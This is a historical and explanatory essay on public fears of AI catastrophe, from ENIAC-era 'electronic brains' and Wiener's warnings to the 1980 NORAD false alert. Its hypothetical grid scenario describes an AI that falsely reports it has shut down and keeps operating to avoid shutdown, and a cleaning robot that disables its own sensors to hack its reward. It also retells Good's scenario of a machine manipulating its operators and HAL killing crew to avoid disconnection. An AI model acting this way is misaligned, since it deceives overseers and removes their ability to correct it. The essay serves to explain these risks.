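# Public fears of AI catastrophe, from computer malfunction to hostile superintelligence

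## What "accident" can mean when the machine is a computer

The fear that computers might cause a catastrophe is about as old as the electronic computer, which the public first learned of in 1946, when the US Army showed one to the press. Since then, people have imagined catastrophes as different as a machine that rules its makers, a faulty chip that starts a nuclear war, and a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Newspapers, novelists, scientists and governments have all helped shape these fears. In recent years most of the argument has been about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, and especially about systems that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

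People often call disasters involving computers accidents. With a boiler or a bridge, the word usually means that something broke or someone made a mistake. A computer can also do harm while every part of it works, because the instructions it follows can be wrong. Researchers therefore use several terms for what most people just call an accident.

### One blackout, five explanations

Suppose a city lets an automated system run its power grid. The system reads sensors on the lines and transformers, sets each power station's output, and cuts off a district when it must to protect the rest. One January evening, half the city loses power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to guide, lists energy grids among the places where losing control of an AI system could do the most damage.

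The simplest explanation is a broken sensor. The thermometer on one transformer has stuck at a normal reading, so the system keeps sending current through the transformer until it burns out, and nearby lines overload one after another. This is a malfunction, in which a system fails to do what its makers built it to do because of a broken part, a bug or an operator's mistake. The people to blame are the crew that skipped the inspection, or the designer who put in one thermometer when two were needed. The remedy is ordinary safety engineering, with spare sensors, testing and regular checks.

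Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a very similar example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind. An AI agent (a system that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line) runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They call this a "mistake", and they think mistakes are much less likely to do severe harm than sabotage or wayward goals, because engineers already know how to contain mistakes. They allow two exceptions. Military competition may push a system into use despite extreme stakes, and a research system may invent something dangerous without recognizing the danger.

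Now suppose every sensor works. The city told the system to keep the cost of electricity as low as possible. Reserve power stations cost money even when idle, so the system shut them down, and when a cold night raised demand, there was no reserve power to meet it. This is a specification failure: a system does what people told it or trained it to do, but that is not what its makers wanted. The blame now falls on the people who chose the target and the officials who approved it. Preventing this failure takes a written account of what the city wants, including the parts so obvious that nobody mentioned them, rather than new thermometers.

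Checking the system against its instructions would not help either, because the system would pass. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, accordingly lists separate tasks for defining a system's purpose and for checking that the system works as specified.

Better technology does not prevent accidents caused by the wrong objective, meaning the quantity that a system tries to maximise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explained that if a designer specifies the wrong one, harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because its objective gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could still break the many other objects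 in the building that the penalty does not cover.

Their cleaning robot, which is rewarded when the office is free of mess, might disable its own vision so that it finds none. This is called reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on the measure its makers train or grade it on without doing the task they meant. A system that runs a power grid and is graded on how many outages household meters report could do the same by stopping the meters from reporting. Better engineering usually makes malfunctions rarer, but Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit such loopholes.

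Suppose instead that the operators noticed the missing reserve in time and tried to shut the system down and run the grid by hand. The system reported that it had stopped but kept sending commands from a backup computer. For an hour the operators and the software worked against each other, and the grid failed. A system that can plan could do this without an instinct for survival, because it cannot lower costs while it is off. Avoiding shutdown would serve almost any other goal for the same reason.

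The condition behind this is misalignment, a lasting gap between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. It can arise when the target is badly chosen, or when the target is fine but the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

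Blame is harder to place in this version because, although the firm trained the system, nobody there wrote down the troublesome goal, and perhaps nobody knew of it. Shah and colleagues propose two layers of defence. The developer first improves oversight of training so that the system acquires the intended goal. In case that fails, the developer also gives the system narrow permissions and monitors it constantly, as a company would with an employee it does not trust.

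The operators suffered a loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Researchers disagree about how severe a case must be to count. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so an hour's struggle over a grid would not qualify. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a scale by Charlotte Stix and colleagues that runs from "deviation" (mild and easy to reverse) through "bounded" loss of control (severe but reversible) to "strict" loss of control (severe and lasting).

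People can lose control of a machine even if it doesn't resist them. If the city's engineers have retired and nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand, the city has lost control through dependence, which researchers call passive loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A city that cannot keep its lights on has therefore lost some control, whether or not any machine has gained it. In this sense, people have long been losing control to systems far less capable than the ones they fear. The definition is illuminating but very wide. The paper lists a failed sensor among the causes of lost control, so the stuck thermometer would count too.

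If an intruder with a stolen password ordered the system to disconnect half the city, the system would carry out the order and cause the same blackout. This is misuse, meaning harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. The intruder is to blame, along with whoever protected the password poorly, and the remedies are policing, restricted access and monitoring for suspicious commands.

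These remedies are in tension with the ones for misalignment, because a system that faithfully follows orders will also follow the intruder's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques that don't are possible in principle.

Finally, structural risk is harm that comes from the setting in which people build and use AI, such as a race between firms, with no single culprit. Such pressures explain why nobody caught the stuck thermometer. The mayor had promised the new system before an election, and the winning firm beat two others for the contract by cutting six months of trials to six weeks. Its engineers then muted an alarm that kept going off during demonstrations. Had this firm insisted on the full trials, a rival offering shorter ones would have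 won.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that discussions of accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. They give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

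The remedy for structural risk has to bind every competitor. For the city, that means a legal minimum for trials, or liability rules that every bidder knows in advance. Binding countries is harder because there is no authority above them to impose the rules.

Blaming "structure" can also become an excuse. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms from AI by who is accountable, and has a separate class, "willful indifference", for makers who foresee widespread harm and allow it for profit or influence. If a firm knew exactly what the muted alarm was for, its conduct looks more like a small case of willful indifference than a result of competition.

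More than one of these explanations can apply to the same night, as the thermometer and the contract show. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas overlap and do not cover every risk.

Of the five cases, the thermometer is certainly an accident, but the term can also cover a system that does exactly what its instructions require. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design, and they included behavior caused by the wrong objective. Other researchers dispute this usage. "Malfunction" has broadened too. Bengio and colleagues apply it to any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, from chatbots that invent legal precedents to scenarios in which humanity permanently loses control of AI. A reader therefore cannot tell from either term alone whether the machine broke.

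### Superintelligence, and two senses of "hostile"

None of the five blackouts requires a highly intelligent machine, and power returns after each one. The largest fears instead concern superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) described it more loosely as extremely powerful "smarter-than-human" AI, and added that worrying about it does not mean predicting that it will come soon.

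In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed one route to superintelligence, which he called an "intelligence explosion". As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would then spot further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It is often mentioned with superintelligence, but one does not require the other. Critch and Russell tell a story in which competing companies automate themselves until they trade mainly with one another. The companies become too useful to stop, and they gradually deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity may die out even though no single machine tried to seize power.

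Writers on these dangers often call the machine hostile. They may mean that it hates people and wants to hurt them, like the robots in many films, or that it is indifferent to people but has goals that conflict with theirs. The grid system that dodged its own shutdown was hostile in the second sense, because its operators were an obstacle to keeping costs low, as a tree fallen across a power line would be.

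Most scholars who warn of such machines mean indifferent ones. The best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that it "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use. Amodei and colleagues likewise argued that an objective covering one aspect of the world may implicitly express indifference to all the others, and that a system will then disrupt those for even a tiny advantage.

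Shah and colleagues call a misaligned system an "adversary", which sounds closer to hatred, but they attribute misalignment to flawed training signals and systems learning the wrong lessons, not to malice. An indifferent system may still deceive people or resist them if doing so serves its goal, and it can arise without anyone building hatred into it.

### How a description picks out a culprit

Each account of the blackout had its own culprit and its own repair. Scholars of the news call this framing, which means describing a problem so that one cause, one culprit and one remedy stand out. In the standard account, *Framing* (1993), the political communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more noticeable, in a way that can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy.

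His example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Reporters singled out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them for atheistic aggression, and endorsed US support for the other side.

The same blackout could be reported as "Faulty sensor cuts power to thousands" or "AI system defies shutdown order". In the first version, the problem is unreliable equipment and the cause is a worn part. The fault is carelessness, and the remedy is inspection. In the second, the problem is a machine that people cannot control and the cause is its goals. The fault is recklessness in building it at all, and the remedy may be to stop building such machines. Neither headline mentions the contract. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a frame includes, since few readers supply an explanation that the text leaves out.

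The effect can be large even when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When told that 400 people would die under that programme, 22 percent chose it.

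Entman added that a single accepted term can convey a whole frame, and that anyone who uses a different term risks sounding unreliable or even incomprehensible. "Accident" may be such a term. He also cautioned that a frame in a text may not affect readers, who bring their own beliefs, so a count of headlines about killer computers is not enough to show what the public feared.

The fear that a superintelligent computer would turn against people may not have come after the fear that computers would break down, though the story is often told that way. Critch and Russell find the danger of advanced machines in fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then in warnings by the computing pioneer Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe today's worry about loss of control as an old one that recent progress has revived.

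Such a list of names shows that the idea was available, but it is weak evidence of how many people held it or whether those who worried about faulty equipment had heard of it. Engineers and generals may have worried about faults while novelists and a few mathematicians worried about intelligent machines, with neither group paying much attention to the other. Fear may have moved from malfunction to hostile superintelligence, or both fears may have existed all along among different people.

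## Electronic brains and the first warnings of machine control, 1946 to the 1970s

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines* that people were creating their own successors. Machines were gaining ever more power to regulate themselves, he wrote, and in time they would rule the world. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, quotes Butler's call to destroy every machine. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a remote country have destroyed their advanced machines for much the same reason.

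Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about artificial workers who rebel and kill all but one human being. Butler's machines win because they keep improving, and Čapek's robots are strong and clever enough to defeat their makers, so neither story depends on a breakdown.

### ENIAC in the newspapers

On 14 February 1946, reporters at the University of Pennsylvania saw ENIAC, a 30-ton computer with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, the glass switches that computers used before transistors. The US Army had paid for it, mainly to compute firing tables for artillery. The mathematician Arthur Burks pressed a button, and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a person would have needed three days to do the calculation. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, a study of the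 event and its coverage, suggests that the Army had reasons to want an impressive demonstration. Leading engineers at MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs had dismissed ENIAC as a waste of money, and the Army wanted public support for a successor.

Martin examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She focused on headlines because earlier research had found that they do much to shape opinion. She noted the nouns journalists used for the machine, the adjectives for its qualities and the verbs for its actions. The clippings came from the papers of two computer inventors, John Mauchly and John Atanasoff, which were among the documents of a lawsuit. Martin assumed the clippings were representative, although they included only what the inventors and their lawyers had kept.

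Newspapers repeatedly described the early machines with the nouns brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and usually credited them with speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* announced the Army's "New Wonder Brain", while other papers wrote of a mechanical Einstein. Photographs showed a few people, small in a room full of wires and lights, who appeared to be serving the machine. Martin argues that such language raised fear as well as hope, but most of the headlines she reprints are admiring. Even when the *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", it was praising the machine for making none of the mistakes a person would.

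Computers of the period "used to go wrong very frequently", the mathematician I. J. Good recalled in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers therefore dealt with malfunctions every day, although the headlines in Martin's collection described a machine that never erred.

The people who built and paid for ENIAC tried to correct this impression. The War Department cautioned that the machine did not replace creative thought, and the *New York Journal-American* printed the caution under a headline about the Army's "Robot Brain". Mauchly, a co-inventor of ENIAC, told the *Baltimore Sun* that it merely freed scientists from long calculations. When a high school student asked him about doing algebra by computer, he replied that the machine could do only arithmetic and that a person had to work out which arithmetic it should do.

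The British physicist Douglas Hartree tested ENIAC and described it in *Nature* in October 1946 as a "calculating machine". The London *Times* reported on his article under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Hartree protested, and the paper printed his letter the following week under a heading that called the term misleading. That same week, the British government's science department issued a press release describing a planned computer, the ACE, as a "New Automatic Brain".

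Martin blames journalists for the image of the computer as an awesome thinking machine and credits scientists with trying to correct it. The government's press release does not fit this account. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore argue that researchers also helped build the myth. They closely read about 100 articles from *Scientific American* and about 100 from *New Scientist*, published between the 1950s and 1975. In a 1950 article, the scientist W. Grey Walter suggested that computer engineers had copied their own brains without realising it. Both magazines had technically minded readers, so the study is better evidence of who told the story than of who persuaded the public.

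Fear was more open in Britain. In October 1946 Lord Mountbatten, the naval commander, gave a widely reported speech about future machines with memory, choice and judgement, which might even play "a rather mediocre game of chess". Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects newspaper reactions to such machines from the next few years. One newspaper warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Another imagined humans driven to extinction by what their own brains had produced. The press found an early version of the ACE computer almost as frightening as the atom bomb. The article quotes these lines as examples of hysteria and doesn't count how common they were, but they show that newspaper readers could encounter the idea of extinction by intelligent machines within about a decade of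 ENIAC.

For most people, the most pressing worry was probably losing their jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes boxes of cartoons and clippings that the historian Charles Yood found in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss tells an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think because it has an electronic brain for that. The film *Desk Set* (1957) combined this fear with a malfunction. A new office computer dismisses the whole research department, the head of the company and the engineer who installed it, who isn't on the payroll. Audiences could laugh because the mistake was so obvious. In 1961 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that of 2,800 employees affected by large new computers at 20 companies, only nine had been laid off, though Yood points out that some firms moved people elsewhere or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.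 The industry nevertheless ran a publicity campaign against the "giant brain" and took its case to Congress.

### Why a machine might escape control

In November 1946 Alan Turing, who had conceived the ACE, rejected the idea that it could fully replace a human brain. By 1951 he was making much bolder claims in public.

In a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing asked his audience to suppose that thinking machines were possible. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he said, people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, humanity would feel greatly humbled. He called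 the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it, if it came at all, within a thousand years.

How seriously Turing meant this is disputed. Oxford University Press interprets the talks as mockery of people who feared intelligent machines, citing his reference to Butler and his remark that the pig or the rat might supersede us too. Another interpretation is that Turing believed in the machines and was mocking intellectuals, who he predicted would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs. In either case, the argument is incomplete, because Turing explained why machines might become cleverer than people but not why they would want control or how they would stop people from switching them off.

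Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a fuller argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that, because nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, they can always step in and change what it does.

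Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest score. If the weights are fixed, it always plays in the same style, and an opponent can learn to trick it. A learning program periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the man who wrote it. The programmer had chosen the factors, but he could not foresee the moves or even the final weights.

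Wiener worried that people might work out what such a machine was doing only long after it had finished, as a driver may grasp the danger only when the car has hit the wall. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because no signals tell him where his limbs are. The delay would make an off switch of little use, because people might not know when to press it.

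Wiener warned that machines could cause harm by pursuing the goals people gave them. An automatic bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" even if the country did not survive. He recalled the tale of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

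These examples describe specification failures, and they may be the clearest early statement of the idea. The factory could ruin its owner with no will of its own and hardly any intelligence. Wiener had reached the same point by 1949, in an essay for the *New York Times* that the newspaper never ran. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines would carry out the orders people actually gave, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

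Wiener also made a less careful argument. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that the two do not go together. He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines grew more capable. This analogy concerns disobedience, whereas the bottle factory does harm by obeying too literally. According to Freethink, press coverage treated Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler, so readers may well have remembered the slave analogy rather than the bottle factory.

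In a 1964 interview, published by U.S. News & World Report as *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Norbert Wiener tried to shift the emphasis to human failings. He agreed that computers could get the upper hand, but blamed "intellectual laziness" and the worship of gadgets. If people ended up less clever than their machines, he said, that would be suicide, not assassination. Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he answered, "If we let them." He still worried about war games with artificial criteria for success, because a computer might win the war "technically and destroy everything". He thought there were no experts on atomic war who could supply better criteria.

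Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In the central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel held that a machine puts out only what people have put in, apart from "an infrequent case of malfunctioning".

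Samuel thus assumed that a machine either does what its programmer intended or breaks. Good described a very similar cliché at computing conferences, that a computer does only what people program it to do "except when it goes wrong". Neither version accounts for the bottle factory, which follows its program perfectly and still harms its owner. Samuel's reply works against the idea of a rebellious slave, because nobody in 1960 had evidence of a machine with a will. But it barely answers the argument about purpose, because Wiener was worried about machines that do exactly what they are told.

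Burck (1964) gave Samuel's views more space in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in *Fortune*. Samuel expected machines to change their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. That would require people to understand still more, so he thought humanity would remain in control. He allowed that an artificial brain as complex as a human one might act independently, but he put the chance of building a reasonable copy at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. His argument that people would first have to show machines how has held up poorly. Developers now train systems without specifying how they should reach their results, and such a system can learn a goal nobody wrote down, like the agent that went to the coin's old spot.

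Samuel's employer wanted customers to stop fearing its products, but he held to his view long after the sales campaign ended. In comments on an early paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed but complained that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. He noted that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he then thought computers would always be far simpler than brains. Samuel conceded that this gap had narrowed a great deal by 1981, but he still thought Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings.

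Burck described three public worries about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent as to humiliate humans, and that their neat answers would tempt people to hand over moral and social decisions. On the third, he cited two researchers, David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, whose warnings included that military computers might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to decide anything. Burck thought they were one-sided and argued that a firm that left its judgement to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors. Competition can also encourage firms to rely on machines in this way, as it did in the case of Uber's disabled emergency brake.

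Good explained how machines might advance rapidly, which Turing's argument had not done. In 1962 he argued that the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the human form evolved in only about the last million, so he reasoned that getting from lizard to baby should mainly require a larger machine and more money. For slightly more money, one could build a baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Scientific progress would then become "explosive", by which he meant far faster than ever before.

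Good guessed that the date would be 1978. His reasoning assumes that a machine's skill at design keeps up with the growing difficulty of designing a better machine. He offered odds on this rather than a proof, and thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. The book's editor added a note that some scientific problems might slow down even a superb machine.

In 1962 Good was optimistic. He suggested that if America and Russia each built such a machine, the two machines would probably decide to connect themselves into one, which could lead to world government. His other papers, which lukeprog quotes, are darker. In 1959 he had written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he discussed the off switch, which would matter less than the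 machine's motives. A very intelligent machine could recommend its own operators, he wrote, choosing well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, or eventually locked up.

Other critics thought that people were already losing control, even without thinking machines. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. The writer Lewis Mumford described a "megamachine" of technology and bureaucracy that even its managers could not control. He liked to tell how the astronaut John Glenn asked to steer his capsule by hand when its automatic controls began to fail. The malfunction in that story is almost welcome, because it gives a person the chance to take over.

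### What surveys found

In 1963 Robert Lee asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements about computers. His survey, published in 1970, is the earliest on these attitudes that later researchers kept returning to. He found two clusters of statements that people tended to answer alike. Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, summarise them as two images of the computer, one as an instrument of human purposes and the other as a relatively autonomous entity. The two were independent, so a person who thought computers useful was neither more nor less likely to see them as autonomous.

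The second cluster included claims that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that they are "strange and frightening". Martin writes that a significant number of people still agreed with such statements in surveys up to 1991, and attributes this to the press of the 1940s and 1950s. The link is plausible, but nobody had measured opinion before the headlines appeared. People who agreed may not have been afraid, either. When Noble and O'Connor put some of Lee's statements to library users in Australia in 1984, "so amazing that they stagger your imagination" was grouped with the positive answers, while the claim that computers have minds of their own, which users cannot alter, was grouped with distrust.

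In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine ran a national survey. The magazine *Creative Computing* put some of the same questions to 843 people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975. About a third had training or experience with computers, and 36 percent were students or aged 20 and under, according to *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976). The magazine did not describe a random sample, so its figures are a rough guide at best.

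| Percentage who agreed | AFIPS/*Time*, adults, 1971 | *Creative Computing*, adults, 1975 | *Creative Computing*, young people, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person cannot escape the influence of computers | about 92 | 92 | 67 |
| Computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number | 54 | 37 | 40 |
| Credit rating data banks are a worthwhile use of computers | 75 | 64 | 64 |
| Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | not compared | 63 | 40 |
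| Computers make mistakes at least 10 percent of the time | not compared | 10 | 10 |
| Programmers and operators make mistakes, but computers are mostly error free | not compared | 67 | 72 |

The fall from 54 to 37 percent in the share of people who considered computers dehumanizing looks like a sign that people were becoming more comfortable with computers, and Creative Computing interpreted it that way. But it may only reflect how many of the respondents were experienced users.

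In the last two rows, about two thirds or more of respondents blamed programmers and operators for computer mistakes, and only a tenth thought that the machines themselves often erred. Creative Computing marked these as the right answers and regretted that the rest of the public was wrong or didn't know. The choice was much like Samuel's, between a faulty machine and a faulty person. No statement covered Wiener's worry that everyone might do their job correctly and the result still be a disaster.

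The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported on a Louis Harris poll from the end of the decade, in which 60 percent of Americans thought that computers had improved the quality of life and slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy. Eighty percent believed that computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly, a fear of misuse that has little to do with computers breaking down or rebelling.

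An Australian survey by Perry Morrison, which Martin dates to 1981, repeated Lee's approach with students at the University of New England. The view of computers as a beneficial tool had accounted for most of the differences between people in Lee's results, but Noble and O'Connor report that the leading factor in Morrison's was a set of negative attitudes: that computers destroy jobs and dehumanize, that they are unreliable, and that they hold power over people's lives. Because the survey covered only students in one Australian town, it cannot show how opinion had changed since 1963. Still, students who worried that computers were unreliable also tended to worry that they were powerful, which suggests that the two fears did not always belong to separate groups of people.

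### HAL and Colossus

In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a 1962 article in a computing magazine, the mathematician Marcia Ascher argued that science fiction was more valuable for its concern with the social and moral side of technology than for its pictures of future computers. Fiction had by then explored the danger Wiener warned of. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in 1947, a year after ENIAC's debut, machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists.

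Two later films gave the public its best-known out-of-control computers. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It reports that an antenna part is about to fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames "human error". When the two waking astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them and three sleeping crew members and tries to lock the other out of the ship.

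In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL appears to malfunction and then resists being switched off. The film never explains HAL's first error, a mistaken report about the ship's antenna, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name and year does. In the novel, the mission's planners had built HAL to report accurately and then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. These conflicting instructions caused HAL's errors, beginning with the antenna report.

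The computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, threatens humanity without malfunctioning or raising the false alarms that troubled real warning systems. Dr Forbin builds Colossus to control America's nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it, much as Good had imagined for his two machines. When the governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until it is restored. Colossus then takes charge of the world and promises an end to war.

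Hong mentions both films as stories of technology out of control, but different precautions would have helped in each. Testing HAL thoroughly with its conflicting orders in place might have exposed the trouble before launch. Colossus would have passed every test its builders set, because they wanted a machine that would prevent war and that no human could overrule.

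## Computer error and accidental nuclear war, 1960 to 1989

The fictional computer Colossus took over the world by threatening to destroy it. Real military computers of the period only had to report whether an attack had begun, but an ordinary fault was still dangerous because it could cause a false warning.

A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. American satellites could detect the heat of its engine seconds after launch, but a computer had to process the signals before an officer could interpret them. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would confirm the attack only when the missiles were about halfway. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner, and by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union faced American Pershing II missiles in Europe with a flight time of 12 minutes or less. The computer scientist Alan Borning wrote in *Computer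 System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), an article for fellow professionals, that the two countries could not run these systems without computers.

A computer fault that would only cause a wrong payslip in a payroll office could, in a warning system, cause a false warning that a president had minutes to fire his missiles or lose them. People could fear this without believing that a machine could think or want anything.

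### The alert of 3 June 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the sensor data and sent its results to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. A NORAD computer constantly sent filler messages to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same form as a real attack warning, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles detected.

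Then a 74175 chip failed in the computer that assembled these messages. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, found that the fault changed some of the zeros to twos, at random command posts and in random fields. Borning, whose main source was this investigation, wrote less exactly that the system began filling the field with random digits. The system used none of the standard methods for catching such errors. In the simplest, the sender adds a digit calculated from the rest of the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check whether anything has changed. Nobody at NORAD could see the mistake either, because NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

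At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, the screens at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing, but SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Borning put the number of B-52 crews at about 100. The SAC screens cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles from submarines, and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. A flying command post took off in Hawaii.

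The officers doubted the warning because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on nuclear forces, used papers declassified later to reconstruct the night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). By his account, the officers' conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and SAC stood down a minute later. Borning's statement that the officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds is probably wrong.

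NORAD left the computers as they were, hoping the fault would return so that engineers could find it. It returned on 6 June, and SAC sent its crews to their bombers again. NORAD then changed the filler messages so that they no longer mentioned missiles, added error checks, and installed a display of its outgoing warnings.

The chip cost 46 cents, which made the story easy to tell. But Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and that the military had to buy its computers under the same rules as machines for payroll and leave records. NORAD's system was conceived in 1968 but did not come into operation until 1979. The senators did not blame the divided command for the June alerts, but they thought it was bad for the system in the long run. The political scientist Scott Sagan later complained that officials preferred to blame cheap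 chips and careless individuals instead of their own organisations.

### The moon, a test and some sunlight

| Date | What the warning showed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A massive Soviet attack, with 99.9 percent certainty | A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon |
| 3 October 1979 | One missile from a submarine, due to land off Oregon | A radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall from orbit |
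| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | A simulated attack had reached the live displays |
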